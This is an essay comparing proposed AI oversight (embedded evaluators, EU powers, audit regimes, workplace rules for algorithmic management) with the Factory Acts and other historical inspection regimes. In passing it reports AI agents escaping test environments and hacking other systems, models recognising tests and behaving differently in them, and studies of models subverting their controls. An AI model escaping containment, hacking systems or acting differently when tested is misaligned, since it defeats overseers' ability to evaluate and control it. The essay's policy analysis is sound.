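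OpenAI's arrangement is weaker still. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but agreed that the company had not kept Altman's promise.

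OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the four as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement that Mowshowitz thought looked a lot like contract work.

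OpenAI's terms depart furthest from the 1833 Act in their rule on interviews. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal. A factory inspector could question anyone in a mill on oath. Under OpenAI's terms, the sub-inspector at Earby could still have reported the hidden children, because he found them himself after the tip-off. But he found them only because he could go back into the mill without asking the owners.

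Of the four, only the Commission can punish a developer. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026), it can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion would risk a fine of €300 million, whereas the 1833 Act capped the fine at £20 regardless of the mill's size.

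The first test of these powers may come soon. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December 2026, said the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October, in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission will be roughly where Horner was after *Ryder v Mills*, with power to penalise but a statute whose wording doesn't cover the conduct.

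### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026, he cited the precedent of banking, where official supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Unlike METR, those supervisors answer to a state regulator. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined legislation that would supply some of the missing authority. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside frontier developers, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

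The waiting period has some of the merit of the fixed working day of 1850, because an inspector can check a date more easily than a judgement about safety. But "much stronger" would be hard to define, and if the developer measured that for itself, an inspector would find the rule much harder to check independently.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The Factory Acts give this charge little support, because there is only weak evidence that large mill owners obtained the 1833 Act to hurt their rivals. *Historical Lessons for AI Regulation* (Lindsey, 2026), a law review note, describes a better precedent for Sacks. America's largest meatpackers first opposed federal inspection, then backed the Meat Inspection Act of 1906 once taxpayers were to pay for it, and smaller competitors found it harder to comply.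 Amodei's outline is aimed at frontier developers, so it presumably wouldn't cover most small AI firms, but it would cover a new company trying to reach the frontier. An industry's support for inspection is a reason to look closely at who would appoint the evaluators and who could dismiss them, but it doesn't settle whether inspection is a good idea.

### When the state should do the auditing

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine audit regimes, most of them American, to answer that question in *Public vs Private Bodies*. The regimes included aircraft certification, medical software approval, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, radio device authorisation and company auditing. Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where the risks were severe and uncertain, claims were costly to verify, the information was sensitive and a few firms dominated the market. Private auditors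 did more where there were many routine checks, as with radio devices.

Stein and colleagues derived a three-step procedure from these cases. A government first assesses how critical an audit is, then identifies who has, or could efficiently acquire, the staff, skills and access to do it, and finally picks the type of auditor that fits. For AI, public bodies and the experts they appoint would run the tests that bear on critical risks and require access to a model's inner workings. Private firms under public supervision could check a company's governance, most of its security, and its models' scores on standard benchmarks. Stein and colleagues warn that auditors have a reason to be lenient when the audited company selects them, because they want to be selected again.

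The study estimates that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public auditing staff. The figure is, by its own description, a rough first approximation scaled to an American industry worth $25 billion in 2024, and the industry has since grown enormously. The study describes who audits in each industry but does not measure whether the audits work. It assumes that a regime suited to its industry's conditions will be effective. The factory record is a warning, since having state officers did not make the Ten Hours Act enforceable.

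### Pace, visibility and expertise

Thirty-one years passed between the 1802 Act and the first salaried inspectors. Parliament later took about two years to replace the ten-hour limit of May 1848 with one that inspectors could check. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR found that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about a hundredfold in two years, though the trend may not last and task length doesn't measure danger. Wheeler similarly argues that regulators had time to catch up with the spindle because it took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe.

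But politics, rather than the slow pace of technology, caused most of the thirty-one-year delay in Britain, so a modern legislature could in principle move faster. Parliament had evidence by 1819 that the visitors had failed, but still left enforcement to magistrates. After Horner lost his test case early in 1850, Parliament passed a new Act within the year.

Passing a law, watching it fail and passing another seems too slow for AI. From 1833 to 1844, the four factory inspectors could make binding rules themselves. That is a better model than the series of statutes, though Parliament evidently came to think it gave the inspectors too much power.

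Another response is to build the inspectorate before deciding on most of the rules. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, calls this strategy "radical optionality". Governments should avoid overregulating for now while they quickly build institutions, channels of information and legal authority. *Radical Optionality*, the essay that sets it out, recommends early reporting requirements and powers to gather information. The Factory Acts partly support that order, since inspectors were appointed seventeen years before the fixed working day was introduced. But those inspectors had limits on hours to enforce from the start, and much of what they learned came from trying to prove offences in court. An agency that only collected reports might learn much less.

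A dangerous tendency in an AI model is also harder to see than a child at a machine. Irving told TIME that the science of evaluation was not strong enough to rule out all risks, so his institute could identify dangers but not certify a model as safe. METR's November assessment found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to weigh it.

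Some factory offences, such as overwork under relays, were also hard to see. Better access helped inspectors find some of them, and it would help with AI too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss risks that arise during training and internal use, and that these risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. An outside evaluator who sees only the finished model is rather like the inspectors' assistants of 1833, whom the law kept out of the workrooms.

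Simpler rules helped the factory inspectors even more. A law could similarly require a developer to monitor every training run, or to complete certain tests before its staff use a new model, and an inspector could check both. But these checks would guarantee less than they did in the mills. When a mill stopped work at six, its workers had their evening, whereas a developer could pass every procedural check and still train a dangerous model. Inspecting AI also poses a problem that factory machinery did not, because models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it.

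Lack of expertise is a smaller obstacle than it seems. Horner learned about cotton mills largely by inspecting them, and the British institute hired researchers away from the companies it tests. But hiring researchers does not provide access or equipment. In early 2025 the institute lacked the infrastructure and skills to study the weights of frontier models, and Irving thought that some experiments could be done only inside the companies.

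The main advantage for anyone copying the inspectorate is the small number of frontier developers. The first four factory inspectors had thousands of mills to cover. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one exercise with a one-month assessment window. But inspecting a developer takes far more work than inspecting a mill. Stein and colleagues think testing for a single threat could require up to a dozen auditors. At that rate, examining five threats at four companies at once would take up to 240 people, compared with METR's six at Anthropic.

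### Steamboats and red flags

Lindsey's note assesses S.B. 1047, a Californian bill on frontier models that the governor vetoed in 2024, against precedents other than the factories, mainly the regulation of American steamboats. An Act of 1838 had federal district judges appoint inspectors but let each inspector decide what counted as safe. In July 1852 at least seventy people died on the *Henry Clay*, and 33 days later Congress passed detailed rules on boilers, lifeboats and pilot licensing. Local officials still enforced them unevenly. In 1865 the *Sultana*, overloaded and running with a badly repaired boiler, exploded and killed an estimated 1,700 people. Congress created a central Steamboat Inspection Service in 1871.

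The sequence took 33 years and nearly reversed Britain's. Congress set detailed standards before it created a central inspectorate, while Parliament appointed central inspectors before it set a limit they could check. Neither system worked well until it had both central inspectors and standards they could check. Lindsey is too generous in suggesting that steamboat safety needed no major reform after 1871. More than a thousand people died when the *General Slocum* burned in New York in 1904, about six weeks after federal inspectors had passed it.

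The other main precedent, Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, suggests restraint. The best known of the Red Flag Acts, it required someone carrying a red flag to walk ahead of any self-propelled road vehicle, and limited speeds to four miles an hour, or two in towns. Its drafters had traction engines of up to fourteen tons in mind, but it also applied to the light motor cars of the 1880s and 1890s, until Parliament relaxed the rules in 1896. Lindsey cites commentators who blame a thirty-year delay for Britain's loss of the early lead in cars. That figure is too high, because petrol cars existed for only about the last ten of those years, though the rules may have discouraged lighter steam vehicles before then. Black and Murray draw a milder lesson from the earlier Act of 1861, which is that Parliament could regulate early because the new vehicles ran on roads that other people already used.

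The choice of precedent strongly influences how early and how strictly a writer thinks government should act. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) arrives at safety cases and export controls by comparing AI with nuclear technology, at retraining and competition policy by comparing it with the Industrial Revolution, and at worries about privacy and concentrated markets by comparing it with earlier computing. He reasonably treats the three comparisons as complementary, but they give a government no basis for deciding which to put first. Writers also choose precedents knowing how each one ended. Stein and colleagues reduce this problem by selecting industries on stated criteria, although their sample contains only regimes that survived.

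The precedents conflict much less over how to organise inspection. The Red Flag Acts show the danger of fixing technical limits too early, but have little bearing on who should employ inspectors. Steamboat and factory regulation both support using paid officers who answer to a central authority and enforce rules specific enough to check. Lindsey also cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose resident inspectors have offices at nuclear plants but report to independent regional administrators. Evaluators embedded at AI developers could work in much the same way, provided a public body appointed them and the developer could not dismiss them.

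## The ten-hour day as a model for protecting workers from AI

The Ten Hours Act of 1847 is a precedent for rules that protect workers whose employers use AI. Manufacturers had warned for years that a ten-hour day would ruin them.

### How the campaign won

Many of the men who campaigned for the Act expected it to shorten their own day too. The economist Nassau Senior, in *Letters on the Factory Act* (1837), accused them of planning this. The mule spinners, skilled men who made up about a twentieth of the workforce, had failed to win ten hours through their unions and knew that Parliament would not restrict adult men's hours, so they asked for a ten-hour limit on everyone under eighteen. Hardly any mill could run without young workers, so the men would have to stop when their helpers did. Senior also dismissed the stories of ill-treated children as unfounded. Horner told him that he had listened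 too readily to model employers, who had never needed a law. But Senior understood how the limit would shorten the men's day. Employers later used relays to prevent this, and the fixed day of 1850 largely restored the effect.

The campaign had strong support in Parliament well before it succeeded. In May 1844 Lord Ashley reminded the Commons that it had voted three times that session for a day of less than twelve hours and twice "virtually" for ten (Hansard, *Hours of Labour in Factories*). He proposed a new clause to bring in an eleven-hour day that October and a ten-hour day in October 1847 (The Spectator, *Postscript*), but the House rejected it. By 1847 Ashley was out of the Commons, and John Fielden, a self-made manufacturer who sat for Oldham, took over the bill. That February Hansard listed petitions in its favour from "an immense number of places".

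Political and economic events also helped the bill. In 1846 Parliament had repealed the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain. Manufacturers had wanted repeal, and in the debates of 1847 supporters of the bill said that the manufacturers had promised to back shorter hours in return for the workers' help. Hansard's *Factories Bill* shows how far the prime minister, Lord John Russell, had moved since 1839, when he opposed a similar bill as cruel because he expected it to cut wages. Bickham Escott, who led the attack on Fielden's bill that day, argued that workers needed every hour of pay while bread was so expensive. But he also complained that the industry had been shortening its hours for six months, and an owner whose mill was already on short time had little to lose at first from a ten-hour limit.

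### Senior's last hour

Senior's main argument against the ten-hour day was that a mill earned its whole net profit in the last hour. His example is a mill with £100,000 of capital, £80,000 in the building and machines and £20,000 in raw materials and wages. It runs for an average of 11½ hours a day and produces goods worth £115,000 a year. Senior divided the day into 23 half-hours, each accounting for £5,000 of the year's output. Twenty of them replace the £100,000 of capital, one pays for wear on the mill and machines, and the last two yield £10,000 of net profit, or 10 per cent. He concluded that cutting the day by an hour would eliminate the profit, and cutting it by an hour and a half would also leave the owner unable to pay for the wear.

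This treats the £100,000 as a fixed cost. But an owner does not replace the building every year. Senior says the £20,000 in materials and wages turns over in a little more than two months, or about five times a year, so the £100,000 must be the annual cost of cotton, coal and wages. A mill that runs for less time uses less cotton and coal, and it pays less in wages because, by Senior's account, almost all mill workers were paid by the piece. The last column below reworks his example with these costs falling in proportion to output.

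| | 11½ hours | 10 hours, on Senior's reasoning | 10 hours, if running costs fall with output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | £115,000 | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Materials and wages | £100,000 | £100,000 | £86,957 |
| Wear on mill and machines | £5,000 | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| Net profit | £10,000 | –£5,000 | £8,043 |

Profit falls by about a fifth instead of turning into a loss. Even if the owner paid the old wages for the shorter day, he would still make some profit unless wages exceeded about 62 per cent of running costs.

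The economist J. Bradford DeLong, in *Senior's 'last hour'*, also points out that Senior failed to see that shorter hours need less working capital. Yet Senior did allow for longer hours needing more. For a thirteen-hour day he added about £2,600 to the £20,000 of working capital, almost exactly in proportion to the extra time. The Spectator's *Mr. Senior's Golden Tooth* attacked the calculation in 1844 but made a different error. It charged the £20,000 once a year instead of five times and so arrived at an absurd profit of £86,000. It was right, though, that wages and materials were the main costs and that a ten-hour mill would earn nearly the same proportion of profit.

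The law later tested Senior's forecast almost exactly. The 69-hour week of 1837 averaged 11½ hours over six days, and the 60-hour week of 1850 averaged ten. As DeLong notes, the industry did not go bankrupt. In 1860, when Parliament was considering similar limits for bleaching and dyeing works, John Roebuck recalled hearing that manufacturers made all their profit in the last half-hour. He said he had "trembled for the manufacturers of England" and opposed Ashley's bill. Now he asked the House whether they had suffered. According to Hansard, another MP, Cobbett, said in the same debate that he and the Member for Manchester, who was leading the opposition to the new bill, had just asked the Home Secretary for more inspectors because the factory population had grown so much. Speeches are weaker evidence than mill accounts, and an expanding trade could have hidden real costs, but the ruin Senior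 predicted did not happen.

He was also wrong about inspection. He expected many educated owners to leave Britain if the inspectors' assistants could enter the workrooms freely, and he had met one who was preparing to move to the Tyrol. Parliament gave the assistants free entry in 1844, and the industry survived.

This history is a good reason to ask AI companies for the calculations behind their forecasts of what a rule would cost. Senior took his profit figures from manufacturers, and Horner warned him that they always aimed "to show for how little they work". But Horner also believed that a ten-hour day would have fatal consequences, so self-interest cannot explain the whole mistake. A regulator has to ask which costs would fall if a company did less, and the answer differs from rule to rule. If a law made a frontier developer delay a training run and its chips sat idle, Senior's assumption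 of fixed costs would be much closer to the truth than it was for cotton. A limit on how a warehouse monitors its staff would not idle equipment in this way.

### Machines, wages and bargaining power

In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) use the cotton industry to argue that new machines do not automatically make workers better off. When machines took over spinning in the late eighteenth century, cheap yarn created well-paid work for people who wove it by hand at home. The power loom then undercut them. Handloom weavers earned about 240 pence a week in 1806 and 99 in 1820, while factory workers' pay stayed at about 120. The number of handloom weavers still rose, from 184,000 to 240,000, because they had few other jobs available, and factories employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820.

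Employers hire according to what one more worker would add (marginal productivity), not output per worker (average productivity). A machine that takes over people's tasks can raise output per worker while reducing what an extra worker adds, and wages may then fall. Wages are more likely to rise if the technology also creates new tasks that need people, or if other industries expand enough to hire those it displaces. The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but he changed his mind within two years.

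Drawing on the historian E. P. Thompson, Acemoglu and Johnson argue that factory workers had less control over their work than weavers at home. A home weaver decided when to work and could talk or sing at the loom, while a power-loom worker kept the factory's hours under close supervision. Factory owners in the same area also had an understanding not to hire anyone who had quit a rival factory.

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers shared widely in the gains only after about 1850, when railways and heavy industry were creating new tasks, and wider voting rights and stronger unions were giving workers more bargaining power. They credit votes and unions much more than factory law. But they also report broad agreement that real wages across the economy rose steadily from the mid- or late 1830s, when few workers could vote, which complicates this timing. The ten-hours campaign is also a partial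 exception, because workers without votes won a national limit through petitions and allies in Parliament, although they gained shorter hours rather than higher pay. Acemoglu and Johnson fear that AI could repeat the early pattern if employers use it mainly to automate tasks and monitor staff, but they insist that employers and governments can choose otherwise.

### Rules for management by software

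Surveillance is a central concern of current proposals on algorithmic management, the use of software to hire, schedule, monitor, assess or dismiss workers. *Algorithmic Management and a New Generation of Rights at Work* (Atkinson and Collins, 2024) describes Amazon warehouse workers whose handheld devices direct them to each item, track their speed and count bathroom breaks as "time off task". Uber's software intervenes when a driver's average rating falls below 4.4 out of 5, and the driver loses the account if the rating does not recover.

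*Regulating AI at Work*, a June 2026 policy brief by the Oxford law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl, offers legislators eight options. These would ban employers from monitoring workers off duty or in private spaces, using data to predict who might join a union, or leaving a dismissal to software. Employers would have to tell workers which systems they use, consult workers' representatives and publish a yearly assessment of the systems' effects. Workers could demand an explanation of a decision and have a person review it. Atkinson and Collins want many of the same rights, as well as a technology representative in every workplace and a specialist regulator to license management software before anyone could sell it in Britain.

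The Factory Acts selected the people they protected by age, sex and industry, on the theory that adult men could look after themselves. Horner wrote in 1837 that workers past childhood were "free agents" and needed no limit below twelve hours. The modern proposals reject that theory. Adams-Prassl would not let employers justify algorithmic management by a worker's consent, because workers are rarely free to refuse. Atkinson and Collins would cover everyone whom software manages, whatever their contract says, unless they genuinely run their own business. Limited coverage left workers unprotected in the bleaching works, which the ten-hour law did not reach. Roebuck read the Commons the evidence of three girls there, aged fourteen to sixteen, who had worked from half past six one morning until half past five the next.

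Some of the new rules would be as easy to check as the fixed day of 1850. An inspector can check whether a system has a licence or whether there is a camera in a changing room. It is much harder to check whether a person was meaningfully involved in a dismissal. Atkinson and Collins say that Amazon's managers carry out the software's recommendations rather than judging for themselves, and that human review of suspected fraud at Uber is little more than a "symbolic act". A manager who approves every recommendation could formally satisfy the rule, much as a relay mill satisfied the ten-hour limit. Adams-Prassl cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a decision counts as automated if the person making it draws strongly on the software's output. But someone still has to establish how strongly the manager relied on it. A duty to meet the worker before any dismissal would guarantee less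 but be far easier to enforce.

None of Adams-Prassl's eight options sets a numerical limit comparable to the ten-hour day, such as a maximum rate of work. This leaves a gap, because software can make each hour more intense without lengthening the day.

His options don't include a new inspectorate either, and rely on courts, existing authorities and workers' representatives. Atkinson and Collins wrote in January 2024 that Britain had no labour inspectorate capable of the job, and would give their regulator powers to inspect and impose sanctions. The failure of the unpaid visitors of 1802 supports them on this point. Atkinson and Collins would also let unions audit the software, a much larger role than the Home Office allowed the workers' short-time committees in the 1840s.

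### What made factories safer

Liability law may prevent harm at work better than inspection does. Jason Crawford's *Someone has to get hurt, occasionally*, published by The Roots of Progress, gives most of the credit for safer American factories to a change in liability law. An injured worker once had to sue, and could lose if he or a colleague had been careless or if the danger was a normal part of the job. Only about one in eight of those who sued received anything. In the 1910s most states brought in workers' compensation, which made the employer pay a fixed sum for almost any injury at work, regardless of fault. This raised the amount a company paid for a death from hundreds of dollars to a few thousand.

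Companies responded by hiring safety engineers, who put guards on machines and redesigned controls so that an accidental knock would turn a machine off. Insurers sent their own inspectors. In the steel industry, injuries fell from 80.8 per million hours worked in 1907 to 9.7 in 1939. Injury rates also fell across American industry, partly because of shorter hours and lower staff turnover. After accounting for both, the historian Mark Aldrich, Crawford's source, estimates that safety measures cut injury rates by about half between 1926 and 1945.

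Canadian evidence supports the same conclusion. Silvestre's *Improving Workplace Safety in the Ontario Manufacturing Industry, 1914–1939* found that safety standards and factory inspection failed to reduce accident rates, and that compensation law gave employers the incentive to invest in safety. By contrast, the US Department of Labor's *Inspection, Enforcement, Compliance* reports that as yearly inspections rose from 250 to almost 2,000, the proportion of factories breaking the law fell from an average of 50 per cent in 1887–1895 to 18 per cent in 1897–1905, even though the law had become stricter. This is evidence that inspectors changed employers' behaviour, but fewer breaches do not necessarily mean fewer injuries, and the larger inspection programme may simply have reached more law-abiding factories.

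Crawford's argument is about the United States, where states typically had fewer than one inspector per thousand workshops, and he says he does not know how Europe's results compared. Britain had rules on fencing machinery from 1844 but no-fault compensation only from 1897. His evidence therefore shows that weak inspection achieved little, but it does not show that inspection cannot work.

Compensation suits harms that can be counted and priced, such as a crushed hand. It could work well for injuries caused by warehouse software that sets too fast a pace. Atkinson and Collins propose making software developers jointly liable with employers, which would create a similar incentive. Compensation suits constant surveillance less well, because often no single event gives the worker a claim.

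### Shorter weeks and displaced workers

Campaigners for even shorter hours soon treated the ten-hour day as a first step. Escott complained in 1847 that Richard Oastler, a leader of the factory movement, was already asking for eight hours, and he predicted a demand for six. Later in the century, supporters of an eight-hour law cited the Ten Hours Act as proof that Parliament would give way again. Advocates of a four-day week can similarly argue that employers have wrongly predicted ruin before, and that workers should take some of AI's gains as free time. But the precedent does not show that employers can afford shorter hours at full pay. The 1847 Act did not regulate wages, and pieceworkers earned less in a shorter day unless their rates or speed went up.

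Limits on hours also protect only people who have jobs, and AI may eliminate some jobs altogether. A ten-hour day in the mills would not have helped the handloom weavers, who worked at home, where the Factory Acts did not apply. By the 1830s many were reportedly working 14 to 16 hours a day for a fraction of their old pay. Senior noticed in 1837 that thousands of them were losing work while the factory hands were fully employed.

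Supporters of shorter hours can reply that a limit spreads the available work among more people. The 1833 Act did this in some mills. Horner found owners who had replaced two children working twelve hours with three working eight, and in 1837 he counted 524 of the 1,289 factories in his district using relays of children. Other owners dismissed every child under thirteen. One manufacturer told Senior he had found a boy in his coal mine who was working there until he was old enough for the factory. In a later debate recorded in Hansard, an MP said the Member for Manchester had claimed that the 1847 Act cost many thousands of children their jobs. If it did, the loss was temporary, because children's share of the cotton workforce later rose again.

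Sharing out the work also depends on employers still needing people to do it, as mill owners needed the spinners' helpers. Software that does a whole job can keep running after the staff go home, and limiting staff hours might encourage an employer to buy more of it. Senior saw something similar in the self-acting mule, a machine nicknamed "the Cast Iron Spinner" that replaced the highly paid spinners.

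A more convincing reply is that a government can limit hours and surveillance for people in work while helping those who lose their jobs through other policies, such as income support and retraining. Acemoglu and Johnson would intervene earlier, by steering AI towards uses that create new tasks for workers. The weavers needed both early intervention and help after losing work, but factory inspectors could not provide either.
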